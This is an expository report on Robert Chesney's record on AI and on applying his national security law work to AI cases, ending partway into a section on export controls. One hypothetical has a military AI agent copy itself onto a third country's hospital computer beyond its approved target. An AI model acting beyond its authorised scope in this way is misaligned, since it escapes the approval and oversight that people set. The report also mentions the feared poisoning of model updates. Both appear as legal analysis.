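# Robert Chesney on AI and National Security Law: Lawfare and the National Security Law Podcast

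## What Chesney has said about AI, and where

Robert (Bobby) Chesney is an American scholar of national security law, which governs what the US government may do in war, espionage, counterterrorism and cyberspace. He is dean of the University of Texas School of Law and a co-founder of Lawfare, an online publication about national security law. In 2017 he started the National Security Law Podcast with Steve Vladeck, a law professor now at Georgetown. Much of the law Chesney has written about over two decades now applies to AI systems that soldiers and intelligence agencies use. He has said far less about AI itself. Apart from his work on deepfakes (realistic fake video and audio), nearly all his comments on AI are about how to train lawyers.

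A *direct statement* is something Chesney wrote or said about AI, with a date and a place. An *application* uses a legal concept from his work to analyze an AI case that he is not known to have discussed. For example, Chesney published an article in 2012 on how military and intelligence activities were converging. Using that article to analyze an AI agent that breaks into foreign networks is an application, and the conclusion is not his opinion.

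### Career and advisory posts

Chesney wrote about terrorism law before he turned to technology. According to the CV published by the University of Texas School of Law, he clerked for two federal judges, litigated in New York for three years and began teaching at Wake Forest University in 2002. His early articles covered terrorism prosecutions, military detention and the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep sensitive evidence out of court. He moved to Texas in 2008 and advised a Justice Department task force on detention policy in the summer of 2009. From about 2012, a growing share of his writing was about cyber operations.

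He also held two federal advisory posts in areas close to AI. From 2006 to 2013 he sat on a science and technology board for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. From 2021 to 2023 he was a member of the Cybersecurity Advisory Committee of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency within the Department of Homeland Security. He was on that committee when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. His CV lists only the posts and their dates, so it doesn't show what advice, if any, he gave on AI.

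Chesney became dean on July 1, 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, which probably explains some of the gap in his record on AI. His 2023 publications are two co-edited volumes on cyber conflict, and his main work in progress is a history of law, terrorism and war. By June 2026 he was no longer teaching. His known statements on AI since 2022 are mostly the kind deans make, in memos and interviews about their schools.

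### Lawfare and the podcast

The Lawfare Institute publishes *Lawfare*'s articles and podcasts, which come from many contributors, in cooperation with the Brookings Institution. The site's biographical page, *Robert Chesney*, credits him with scholarship on cybersecurity and national security and does not mention AI. Lawfare covers AI heavily, but through other contributors. In July 2025, *Lawfare Presents* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2025) announced *Scaling Laws*, an AI policy podcast that Lawfare runs jointly with the University of Texas School of Law. Chesney co-founded Lawfare and leads the law school, but he does not host the show, and the views that Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein express on it are their own.

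His own podcast grew out of a national security law course he was teaching with Vladeck. In Texas Connect's *Hosts of ‘National Security Law Podcast’ share sound insights* (2019), Vladeck explained that they decided to record the conversations they were already having, partly to show that two people could disagree "without being disagreeable". They usually recorded in one take, with light preparation, and closed with a segment about television or sport that they call "frivolity". Texas Connect dates the start to January 2017. The Strauss Center, a University of Texas research centre that Chesney directed until 2022, gives spring 2017 on its *National Security Law Podcast* page. Lawfare carries the episodes but states on its own *National Security Law Podcast* page that it "exercises no editorial control over this podcast".

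The hosts made 42 episodes between early January and early December 2019, then slowed down. The last episode listed is Episode 247, dated August 7, 2024, which covers the plea deals in the September 11 prosecutions and the Supreme Court's ruling on presidential immunity. Twenty episodes came out after ChatGPT's release, with one in December 2022, sixteen in 2023 and three in 2024. The hosts had bet on how many episodes they would make in 2023, and in the notes to that year's last episode they conceded that Chesney had lost by more than a dozen. Episode 247 was still at the top of the National Security Law Podcast's own site in late July 2026 and of Lawfare's listing in early August. An item from late December 2025 in LanguaTalk's listing for *The Lawfare Podcast* is a repeat of an old episode, run in Lawfare's archive series, and not a revival of the show.

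The podcast covers only about the first twenty months of the ChatGPT era, and its show notes, the short published descriptions of each episode, contain almost nothing on AI. The index *Explore every episode of the podcast The National Security Law Podcast* reproduces full notes for Episodes 104 to 146, 233 to 237, 246 and 247. The notes for those fifty episodes contain one reference to an AI tool, in Episode 233, and none to deepfakes, AI chips or autonomous weapons. The topics listed for other episodes from 2023 and 2024 include the Trump prosecutions, Guantánamo and foreign intelligence surveillance. The hosts tagged Episode 245 with fourteen subjects, including Gaza and the New York Mets, but not AI.

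The hosts did not always list what they discussed, so a topic missing from the podcast's notes may still have come up in the recording. The notes for Episode 137, which is an hour long, name no topics and contain only a joke about the hosts' failure to write any notes. For Episode 128, the hosts published a fill-in-the-blanks word game. Chesney gave at least four public talks on deepfakes between December 2018 and December 2019, yet the word does not appear in any of the 43 sets of notes from that period. He may have kept his own research off the show for a year, but it seems at least as likely that it came up and nobody wrote it down.

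### Episode 233

"This Episode Was (Not) Written by ChatGPT", released on February 14, 2023, is the one episode of *The National Security Law Podcast* with a visible AI element. According to the show notes (Chesney and Vladeck, 2023), two law students, Sam Libby and Alex Rigby, joined the 73-minute episode as co-hosts, a spot they had earned by supporting a charity for students in public interest work. The legal topics were the shooting down of an unidentified object by American F-22s on orders involving the Canadian prime minister, and a terrorism prosecution that twenty years earlier might have become a fight over the military detention of a US citizen. The notes also list "lots of questions posed to ChatGPT!"

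There is no published transcript of the episode, and the notes don't indicate what the questions were about or what the hosts thought of the answers. The line comes after the Super Bowl in the notes, so the questions may have been part of the frivolity segment, but that is a guess. Episode 233 shows that Chesney was trying out the chatbot on air within eleven weeks of its release, but it isn't evidence of his views on AI and national security.

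### The direct statements

Chesney came to AI through deepfakes, publishing on them with the law professor Danielle Citron in 2018 and 2019. In July 2018 he discussed them on The Cyberlaw Podcast's *Episode 227* and on a panel, a recording of which was released on *The Lawfare Podcast* (Patja). He discussed them again in an interview published in January 2020 on *The Lawfare Podcast* (Patja, Chesney and Citron, 2020). Most people still cite him for the deepfakes research. Of the eleven items from 2022 to 2026 in the University of Texas School of Law's *Robert M Chesney in the Media*, seven are articles by others that draw on that research. One other item concerns AI, and it is about his law school.

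Chesney has made two longer statements about AI since ChatGPT, the first in a May 2024 interview (Roberts, *The Future is Built Here*). Asked about AI as an educator and a lawyer, he answered "I'm excited about it!" and said he had followed the field closely since the deepfakes article. He thought every law school would have to adapt to some extent. His own school's strategy was to give staff AI tools for ordinary business operations, teach students what the tools "can and cannot do for lawyers", and have faculty write more on the law of AI. National security came up only in relation to management. He said the field had taught him to think about how objectives, strategies, institutions and tactics fit together, and he was applying that to running the school.

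Two years later he was more worried. On June 16, 2026, he sent his faculty an eight-page memo, *AI and Legal Education*, and two of the three challenges it describes concern damage that AI could do. He kept the three-part strategy but put education first. Overall, he argues that traditional legal training and AI training do not compete, because the lawyers who do best will have both expert judgment and skill with the tools.

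Chesney wrote that years of conversations with alumni and employers had convinced him that the school owes students training in AI skills. His general learning objectives include how models work, how to choose among them, how to connect them to data, how to build agents, what the services cost and how to verify output. He put particular stress on verification. His legal objectives add the main uses of AI in practice and its effect on professional ethics, attorney-client privilege and data security. Students already had access to Harvey and Legora, two AI platforms built for legal work, and he expected everyone at the school to have licences from leading AI companies by the autumn. The school would teach the skills in existing courses and non-credit practical sessions.

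Chesney reported that the faculty had almost entirely abandoned take-home exams and moved toward supervised exams on locked-down software. This didn't address writing seminars, where students spend months on a paper, mostly unsupervised. Some colleagues required seminar students to document their AI use and graded them partly on how well they used it. Chesney called that good enough for some and asked the others to come up with an approach of their own.

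Chesney argued the third challenge, "cognitive de-skilling", at most length. The term means losing a mental ability once a technology takes over the task that exercised it. He traced the worry to Plato's *Phaedrus* and conceded that some losses are harmless, such as that of his own 1990s skill at checking citations in printed volumes. But he argued that students learn to reason as lawyers by reading hard material and synthesising it before class. Students have always had shortcuts, such as commercial study guides. He expected AI to tempt more of them, more often, because it is always available, private, wide-ranging and able to keep up a conversation, though he added, "I would love to be wrong about that."

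A professor cannot reliably keep AI out of unsupervised settings, so supervised ones become more valuable. Class time becomes "the sole context in which a professor can be certain" that a student is thinking and speaking without AI, and lecturing wastes it. Chesney therefore asked his colleagues to use the Socratic method more, questioning one student at length in front of the class, and to make sure that the student is not reading from a screen.

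Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026) reported the memo the next day and included objections from other scholars. Daniel Linna of Northwestern agreed that de-skilling is real but said a student may face Socratic questioning only one to three times in a course. He would rather have schools build AI tutors that offer unlimited practice. Julian Nyarko of Stanford called the evidence "complicated". In a Cornell study, students who used AI on a first task did worse and gave up sooner on later ones, but a similar study at the University of Minnesota Law School found no such harm.

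Nyarko's point is more damaging than Linna's, since Chesney cited no studies and his case rests on a prediction about how students will behave. Linna's objection only partly answers the argument. Chesney had already praised AI tutors in the memo, but he wanted the classroom to provide certainty about who is doing the thinking, and even a good tutor cannot provide that when students use it at home. In an email to Bloomberg Law, he also denied that the approach was "top-down in the sense of mandating one-size-fits-all". His approach is softer than that of some of his peers. Columbia's law school, for example, prohibits generative AI on all exams and graded papers.

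Both the interview and the memo are about legal education. The memo stresses human judgment and checking output, but Chesney did not connect these points to human control of weapons or intelligence analysis, so any such application is the reader's own.

### Findings on four subjects

No known statement by Chesney deals with a government's own use of AI to pick targets, sift intercepted communications or run secret operations, though he has done related legal work. He and Citron did write about what deepfakes could do to defence and intelligence activities, but their concern was forgeries that deceive a government or its public.

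Chesney has written and lectured on the law of cyber operations for more than a decade, and in June 2019 he and Vladeck discussed reported American operations against Iran and the Russian power grid. None of this material that is published in writing deals with operations that AI carries out or assists.

There is no known statement from Chesney on export controls for AI chips or models. Export controls are the rules that require a licence before certain technology goes abroad. Here too, the only material found is related legal work, and it is less closely related to the topic. The hosts discussed the president's emergency economic powers in 2019 and TikTok in 2023 and 2024.

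The search found no statements by Chesney on how Washington should regulate AI developers or whether it should override state AI laws. His article with Citron reviewed possible legal responses to deepfakes, but deepfakes are only one use of AI. The first episode of *Scaling Laws* covered the collapse of a proposed federal moratorium, but the hosts were Frazier and Rozenshtein, not Chesney.

The evidence for all four findings is incomplete because Chesney's CV omits his Lawfare posts and lists no talks after November 2021. No Lawfare post by him connecting AI to any of the four subjects has been found, but this is weaker evidence than a complete list of his posts would provide. The CV also gives only the titles of some events he took part in where AI may well have come up, including a March 2021 panel on technology and competition with China.

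## Military and intelligence operations: who may order them and who must be told

Chesney's work on secret American operations abroad covers who must approve them and who in Congress must be told. These rules apply whatever tool the government uses, so they also govern an operation that an AI system carries out.

### Why the old categories stopped working

American lawyers call military authority "Title 10" and intelligence authority "Title 50", after the parts of the US Code that deal with each. Chesney (2012) opened *Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate* with the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, which fits neither label well. Navy SEALs from Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which runs the military's most secret units, carried out the raid, and a JSOC admiral held actual command. Yet the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, called it a "title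 50" operation and said he had exercised overall command.

Chesney argued that military and intelligence operations had been converging since at least the 1980s, and much faster after September 11. JSOC and the CIA's counterterrorism centre had each learned to gather intelligence, influence events and kill people outside combat zones. They also worked together. Press reports he collected described mixed teams in civilian clothes driving Toyota trucks in Afghanistan, Iraq and Yemen, and Air Force personnel flying CIA drones over Pakistan.

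Chesney thought cyber operations were especially hard to classify because the same code can be used to collect intelligence or to cause damage. Cyber Command, which runs the military's network operations, also shared a base, some staff and a head with the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency.

The convergence mattered because the accountability rules depended on clear distinctions between collecting intelligence, covert action and military activity. The CIA had to get the president's approval for a covert action and tell Congress, but the military could sometimes run an equally risky secret operation without doing either. Chesney thought it "possible, if not probable" that the rules no longer covered a growing set of very sensitive operations, including killings in countries that had not consented.

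### How the rules sort a secret operation

In *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations*, a 2020 Hoover Institution paper that became a book chapter in 2022, Chesney explained that the covert action statute applies by default to every part of the government. Whether the actor is military or intelligence matters mainly because the military has its own exception. Outside declared wars and conflicts reported under the War Powers Resolution, an executive order also assigns covert action to the CIA unless the president decides otherwise.

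A covert action is an operation meant to have an effect abroad while the American role is neither apparent nor acknowledged. Soldiers on a *clandestine* mission hope that nobody notices it, whereas the government expects that people may notice a *covert* one and plans to deny responsibility. The covert action statute exempts activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence. A hacker who only copies files from a foreign network is therefore outside the covert action rules, but one who uses the same access to break something needs another exception to stay outside them.

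For the military, that exception is "traditional military activities", and officials argued for years over whether it covered hacking. Some asked whether a cyber operation was similar enough to older military operations. Others relied on a compromise between Congress and the George H. W. Bush administration, which required service members to command and carry out the whole operation, and hostilities to be under way or planning for them to have been approved. Congress tried to settle the matter in 2011 with wording that Chesney found unclear. In 2018 a conference report complained that the executive branch had "squandered years in interagency deliberations", while the Pentagon could propose only operations it was willing to conduct openly.

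Congress then settled the question in Section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*. It provides that a clandestine military cyber operation "shall be considered a traditional military activity", and defines "clandestine" to include operations that the government does not intend to acknowledge. Chesney welcomed the result, but in a 2019 Lawfare post, *Covert Military Information Operations and the New NDAA*, he called "clandestine" "the wrong word for that job", since Congress was describing deniable operations.

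The exception also changes who must approve an operation. A covert action needs a written presidential "finding". Congress added this requirement in 1974, after revelations that the Nixon administration had directed the CIA to spend millions trying to keep Salvador Allende from winning power in Chile. A president who has signed a finding cannot later claim ignorance, and Chesney argued that this gives the White House a selfish reason to screen out bad ideas. Either the president or the secretary of defense can approve a secret military cyber operation, and the approval need not be in writing. Chesney judged this requirement weaker, because it may not bring in views from outside the military, but "not meaningless".

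Even after the executive branch approves an operation, the president may still need permission from Congress. *Computer Network Operations and U.S. Domestic Law*, Chesney's Lawfare introduction to his 2013 article on the subject, lists four questions, including what gives the government authority to act. Section 1642 of the defence act passed in 2018 partly answered that question by letting Cyber Command act against an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. For other targets, the president can rely on a statute authorising force or on the Constitution. Executive branch lawyers say the president needs permission from Congress only for "war", which they define largely by the danger to American troops. They read "hostilities" in the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law meant to limit presidential wars, in much the same way.

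Hardly any cyber operation meets those definitions, since the people conducting it are usually far from danger. Chesney warned that this way of thinking was becoming dated. He wrote that if the real concern is escalation into a wider conflict, the logical foundations of the executive branch's position "are eroding".

### Notice to Congress

The president must report a covert action finding to the House and Senate Intelligence Committees, normally before the operation starts. Military cyber operations go to different committees, and usually afterwards. Under section 395 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the secretary of defense must send written notice of any "sensitive military cyber operation" within 48 hours after it. The notice goes to the Armed Services and Appropriations Committees of both houses. An operation, offensive or defensive, is sensitive if it meets all of these conditions:

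- The US armed forces carry it out.
- They intend a cyber effect against a foreign terrorist organisation or a country, including that country's forces and proxies elsewhere. The United States must either not be in hostilities with the target or not have publicly acknowledged that it is.
- Officials determine that it carries a medium or high level of at least one listed risk, or the secretary decides that it should count. The risks include political retaliation, unwanted detection and collateral effects, meaning effects beyond the target. Medium or high collateral effects that actually result also qualify.

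Training exercises are exempt if all affected countries consent, as are covert actions, which have their own reporting system. The secretary must also brief the same committees every quarter on military cyber operations. Section 396 requires a separate notice within 48 hours after the military uses an approved cyber capability as a weapon.

This is the text as of August 2025, before the defence act of that December. Chesney's 2020 paper describes a simpler version, which required notice of any operation meant to have effects abroad in places where US forces were not in hostilities. Congress rewrote the definition in January 2021, so his paper does not give the current threshold.

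In the defence act of 2019, Congress extended much of this scheme to information operations, such as military propaganda on social media. The act treated secret information operations as traditional military activities and required quarterly reports, but it included no 48-hour rule. Chesney called this omission "probably a mistake". For example, if the Pentagon used AI to run thousands of fake online personas abroad, Congress might learn of it under the 2019 provision alone only months later, when the campaign could already be over.

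### Which of his reforms Congress adopted

Of the four recommendations Chesney made in 2012, Congress has come closest to adopting the one on cyber operations. He wanted a statute confirming that the military could attack computer networks in defence of the country or under an authorisation to use force, and requiring timely notice to the Armed Services Committees. The acts of 2017 and 2018 provide most of this.

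He also wanted the president, or at least the secretary of defense, to approve every unacknowledged military operation outside a combat zone. Congress imposed that rule for cyberspace in 2018. For physical operations, he cited press accounts that Robert Gates, as defense secretary, had insisted on such approval for lethal missions as a matter of policy. He thought Congress should at a minimum make that policy law. In his 2020 paper, he still described laws that reserve particular military decisions for particular officials as unfamiliar.

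Congress has enacted only part of Chesney's proposal on notice. It created a reporting rule for missions to kill or capture people outside recognised areas of hostilities, and the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military operations* (2016) set the deadline at 48 hours. Chesney also wanted the committees' chief lawyers to attend even the most restricted briefings, which can currently be limited to eight senior members of Congress, the "Gang of Eight". Adding the lawyers would have made it a "Gang of Twelve", but Section 395 does not provide for this.

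The cyber statutes also leave out his remaining proposal, that every agency, including the CIA, should follow the law of war wherever it applies. He did not ask for a similar promise to respect other states' sovereignty, because he was unsure when international law forbids secret operations on foreign territory.

The overlap does not show that Congress was following his advice. The conference reports he quotes are about the Pentagon's trouble getting missions approved, which would have been reason enough to act. He was pleased with the outcome and wrote that Congress and the executive branch had "cooperated effectively". He also said that only extensive interviews with the people involved could show how well the notice rules work.

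### Application: an AI agent spreads to a third country

This hypothetical example is not Chesney's. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) adopts IBM's definition of an AI agent as a system that can pursue a specific goal with limited supervision. Suppose Cyber Command sends an AI agent to disable a server that Russian military hackers are using in a sustained campaign against the United States. The secretary of defense has approved the plan, and the government intends to deny any role. The agent chooses its own route and, without anyone having planned it, copies itself onto a hospital's computer in a third country and disables that too.

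The operation is easy to classify under the rules. Cyber Command is military, the government meant to hide its role, and section 394 makes the operation a traditional military activity. Using AI does not change this, but it might have under the older compromise, which covered only operations that service members carried out entirely themselves. A lawyer could argue that an AI agent choosing its own path was doing part of the work. The 2018 wording avoids this problem in cyberspace, but the problem could return for secret AI operations elsewhere, such as one using a drone that selects its own route and target.

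Approval is a harder question because the secretary approved an attack on one server, not on a hospital. Section 394 doesn't address how far an approval extends when software departs from the plan. The spread could be either part of an approved operation that went wrong, like a bomb that misses, or a separate act that nobody authorised. The first reading seems better. Under the second, the spread still wouldn't be a covert action, since nobody intended to influence the third country, so no approval rule would apply to it.

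Chesney saw part of this problem in 2012, when he wrote that a cyber operation might have unpredictable effects on servers around the world. Conventional malware can also escape, but programmers write the rules for how it spreads, and a lawyer can review them before launch. An agent makes some of those choices after the secretary has approved the operation. For the approval to mean much, the secretary would have to set limits in advance on where the agent may go, how long it may run and when it must stop and ask, but Section 394 does not require such limits.

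Notice to Congress depends on where the agent was supposed to go, which here was Russia. If the United States is not in acknowledged hostilities with Russia, and officials rate the damage to the hospital as medium or high, the Pentagon must notify the committees within 48 hours, even if the planners had expected no collateral effects. But someone has to discover the damage and rate it. The 48 hours are also counted from the operation, and the statute doesn't specify when an operation ends if copies of the agent are still running.

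If the United States were openly at war with the country that owned the server, the intended target would fall outside the definition. The accident in the neutral country would not bring the operation within the definition, because nobody intended an effect there. Nor could the secretary do so by designating the operation as sensitive, since the other conditions must still hold. The committees might learn of the operation within 48 hours under the separate rule on cyber weapons, if the agent counted as one. Otherwise they would have to wait for the quarterly briefing.

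Chesney's 2012 proposal would have covered this case. It would have required notice of cyber operations that "have or are likely to have significant consequences" outside the combat theatre, regardless of intent. Congress chose a test based mainly on intent, which suits a weapon that goes where its operators send it, but Chesney's test is better for an agent that chooses its own route.

### What notice cannot answer

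Even a better notice rule might not be enough. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI makes an old oversight problem worse. The first black box is secrecy, which already keeps the public, and often Congress and the courts, from seeing what national security agencies do. AI adds a second box inside the first, because the officials who use a system may not understand how it reached its result. They may then be unable to explain that result even to the few outsiders with access to the agencies' secrets.

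In the hospital case, the committees could learn from a notice who approved the operation, what the target was and which country the agent strayed into. Members could then demand limits on future agents or cut off funding, as Congress did for a CIA programme in Angola in the 1970s after learning of it through the covert action rules. But the committees could not learn why the agent selected the hospital's computer, or whether it would do so again, unless the Pentagon had found out. Notice given after the operation also could not prevent the damage.

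Chesney argued that officials take more care when they know that someone outside will hear what they did, so his case for notice does not require members of Congress to understand every detail. With AI, a commander who expects to explain an accident to Congress still has a reason to test the agent first and keep good logs. But fear of embarrassment won't make an unpredictable system predictable, and Deeks's objection holds on that point.

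Record-keeping would address the inner box more directly. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished marking up in June 2026. The bill would require autonomous weapons and military AI systems to keep records of their target selection data and logic, and would create a repository of failures and near misses. A log of what a system did would help investigators considerably, but a record of its "logic" may be less useful because the reasons an AI model gives for an action are not always what produced it.

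### Autonomous weapons

No direct statement by Chesney on autonomous weapons has been found. His 2012 article discusses armed drones at length, but people flew those drones by remote control.

As of mid-2026, Pentagon Directive 3000.09 permitted autonomous weapons subject to a review process and "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the Arms Control Association says has lacked a clear definition. The directive's 2023 text exempts cyber capabilities like the agent above. On December 2, 2026, Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the department was moving ahead with the autonomous weapons command Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

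## Government power over technology companies: sanctions, export controls and the courts

Private companies own the most capable AI systems, so the government's power over those companies matters as well as the rules for its own operations. Chesney and Vladeck covered three uses of that power on the podcast, and in 2009 Chesney wrote about how far judges should trust the government's account of the facts. Two disputes in 2026 between the Trump administration and the AI company Anthropic raised the same issues. Chesney has made no known comment on either dispute or on federal AI policy.

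### Three podcast episodes

In August 2019 President Trump tweeted that American companies were "hereby ordered" to look for alternatives to China. Days later the hosts released Episode 133, "You Are 'Hereby Ordered' To Listen To This Podcast". According to the notes in *Explore every episode of the podcast The National Security Law Podcast*, they discussed whether the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) could support an order barring US companies from doing business with Chinese ones.

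Under IEEPA, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. An exception, the Berman Amendment, bars the president from using this power to control "informational materials" such as books and films. When Trump used IEEPA in 2020 against TikTok, a video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, federal judges blocked the main restrictions partly because of the Berman Amendment. In August 2020, Chesney published a Lawfare primer on the legal tools available against TikTok, including IEEPA.

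The hosts listed President Biden's executive order on commercial spyware as a topic for Episode 236, in April 2023. The order barred federal agencies from using commercial hacking tools that endangered US security or that foreign governments were likely to abuse. It relied on the government's power as a customer, so spyware firms lost federal business but could still sell to others.

In Episode 246, in June 2024, the hosts discussed the new law forcing TikTok's sale. There appears to be no published transcript of any of these three episodes, and the notes list subjects but not the hosts' positions, so the arguments below are the litigants'.

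### Three arguments against the TikTok law

In April 2024, Congress passed a law giving ByteDance until January 19, 2025 to sell TikTok's American business. If it did not sell, app stores and hosting companies would face heavy fines for carrying the app. Schutzen writes in *TikTok on the Clock* that lawmakers argued Chinese law could compel ByteDance to hand over data or manipulate content. In their notes, Chesney and Vladeck named three possible grounds for challenging the law: free speech, the taking of property, and bill of attainder, the last of which they called "perhaps the sleeper topic".

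The free speech argument is that TikTok speaks when it chooses which videos to show and its users speak when they post them, so a law that shuts down the app or forces a change of owner burdens speech. Congress acted partly out of fear of Chinese propaganda, which makes the law look like a regulation of content, and courts uphold content regulations only if no less restrictive measure would work. TikTok argued that disclosure rules or a security agreement would have been enough. The government denied that it was regulating content and said the law targeted a foreign adversary's control of the app and access to its data.

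The property argument rests on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. TikTok's American business is property, and a forced sale on a nine-month deadline could destroy much of its value, especially if China refused to let the sale include the recommendation algorithm. Congress offered no compensation. The argument is weakest in assuming that the forced sale and the lost value amount to a taking, since ByteDance would keep the sale price and governments often restrict products they consider dangerous without paying the owners.

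The Constitution forbids Congress to pass a bill of attainder, which is a law that punishes a particular person or group without a trial. TikTok had to show that this ban protects companies, that Congress had singled it out, and that the law amounted to punishment. Courts have generally assumed the first point, and the second was easy to show because the law named both TikTok and ByteDance. Volokh and Bambauer discussed the attainder question with Alan Rozenshtein on *Free Speech Unmuted*.

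The hard question was whether banning TikTok would count as punishment. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a law that removed the Russian company Kaspersky's software from government networks. The court found that Congress meant to prevent harm, not to punish. But Kaspersky had lost only its federal customers, while TikTok stood to lose all its American ones.

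The D.C. Circuit rejected all three arguments, along with an equal protection claim, in December 2024. A Hoover Institution discussion covers the ruling claim by claim. The Supreme Court also upheld the law on January 17, 2025, Just Security reported. It ruled only on the free speech claim because TikTok had not raised the other two there. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, treated the law as content-neutral, and held that keeping Americans' data from China justified it. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a forced sale of this kind is a taking or an attainder. TikTok avoided a full ban through a restructuring deal announced in early 2026.

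### When judges should believe the government

In the TikTok case, the justices gave weight to the government's predictions about what China might do with the data, though they did not rely on its classified evidence. Chesney's *National Security Fact Deference*, a 2009 article in the *Virginia Law Review*, had examined this kind of deference to the government's claims about facts, as opposed to its reading of a statute or its choice of policy. A judge might have to decide, for example, whether a Guantánamo prisoner belonged to al-Qaeda, or whether releasing a document would damage security.

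Supporters of deference argue first that intelligence agencies are more likely than courts to be accurate, because they have information that courts lack and analysts who know how to interpret it. Agencies can also act faster and keep secrets better. Supporters add that the Constitution gives the president a leading role in defence, and that voters can punish a president who gets it wrong.

On the other side, the executive is a party to the lawsuit and has a reason to overstate its case. Secrecy makes its mistakes harder to catch. The agency may also have expertise but not have used it on the claim its lawyers are defending. In *Korematsu* (1944), the Supreme Court accepted the army's claim that military necessity justified removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Decades later, researchers found that government lawyers had withheld evidence against that claim. Courts also have their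 own constitutional duty, which is hard to perform if they accept whatever the executive tells them.

Chesney wanted judges to ask whether the executive's supposed advantages were real for the particular fact in dispute, rather than always deferring or always refusing to defer. Under that approach, the government can still win on a prediction that its experts have studied, but it can't win just by invoking national security.

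### Application: the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

This application of Chesney's test is not his own. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

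On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk, relying on two statutes:

- Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them.
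- Section 4713 of Title 41, from a 2018 law, gives agencies a similar power, but it covers sabotage or manipulation by any person.

Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation and the orders of February 27 in a federal trial court in California. Its challenge under Section 4713 went to the D.C. Circuit.

The government's case came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael argued that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations, had become hostile in the press, and could disable or alter Claude during combat. Anthropic answered that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before use. It also argued that the government was punishing the company for speaking publicly about AI safety.

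The government did not dispute the technical evidence. It relied instead on the risk that Anthropic might secretly poison a future update, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. On this account, Anthropic differed from other AI developers in that the Pentagon no longer trusted it.

In her August 27, 2026 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for protected speech and had failed to give it notice and a chance to respond. Lin held that Section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not a supplier that argues openly over contract terms. Even under "maximum deference", the designation failed because nobody had given a concrete reason to expect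 sabotage. The government's own conduct suggested otherwise. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude as essential to national security, and on March 4 Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close".

The D.C. Circuit, however, refused in April to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case went on. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. At the argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The court ruled for the Pentagon on September 25, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)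 reported. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises the opinion, in which Katsas held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Under Chesney's test, the Pentagon's strongest argument is that it was predicting how a supplier might behave. Officials who run military systems are better placed than judges to make that prediction, and a judge's mistake could endanger soldiers. Rao's argument that the model is a black box is weaker, because every rival model is also a black box, so this can't explain why the Pentagon excluded this company.

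The Pentagon's process also counts against its prediction. Its regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while negotiating the disputed contract, and dated it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Michael said a reorganisation had given his office responsibility for AI risk, and it may well have had the right experts. But the memo contained no technical account of how Anthropic could interfere, and the government later abandoned its main claim. A judge following Chesney would have little reason to defer to the memo. Section 4713 may still help the government, because its broader wording does not require the government to show that Anthropic is an adversary.

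TikTok's attainder argument would not have helped Anthropic, because the Constitution's ban on attainders restrains legislatures and this order came from the executive, even though it singled out Anthropic by name. The right to notice and a hearing served a similar purpose in Lin's court.

CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words described different threats. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. On November 20, with the request apparently still pending, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the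 executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

### Application: export controls on Anthropic's models

Chesney did not make this application either. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a "de facto" licensing system for AI models, run under a framework that the Trump administration had not published by October. Conner lists basic facts that outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether a developer may share them with other governments.

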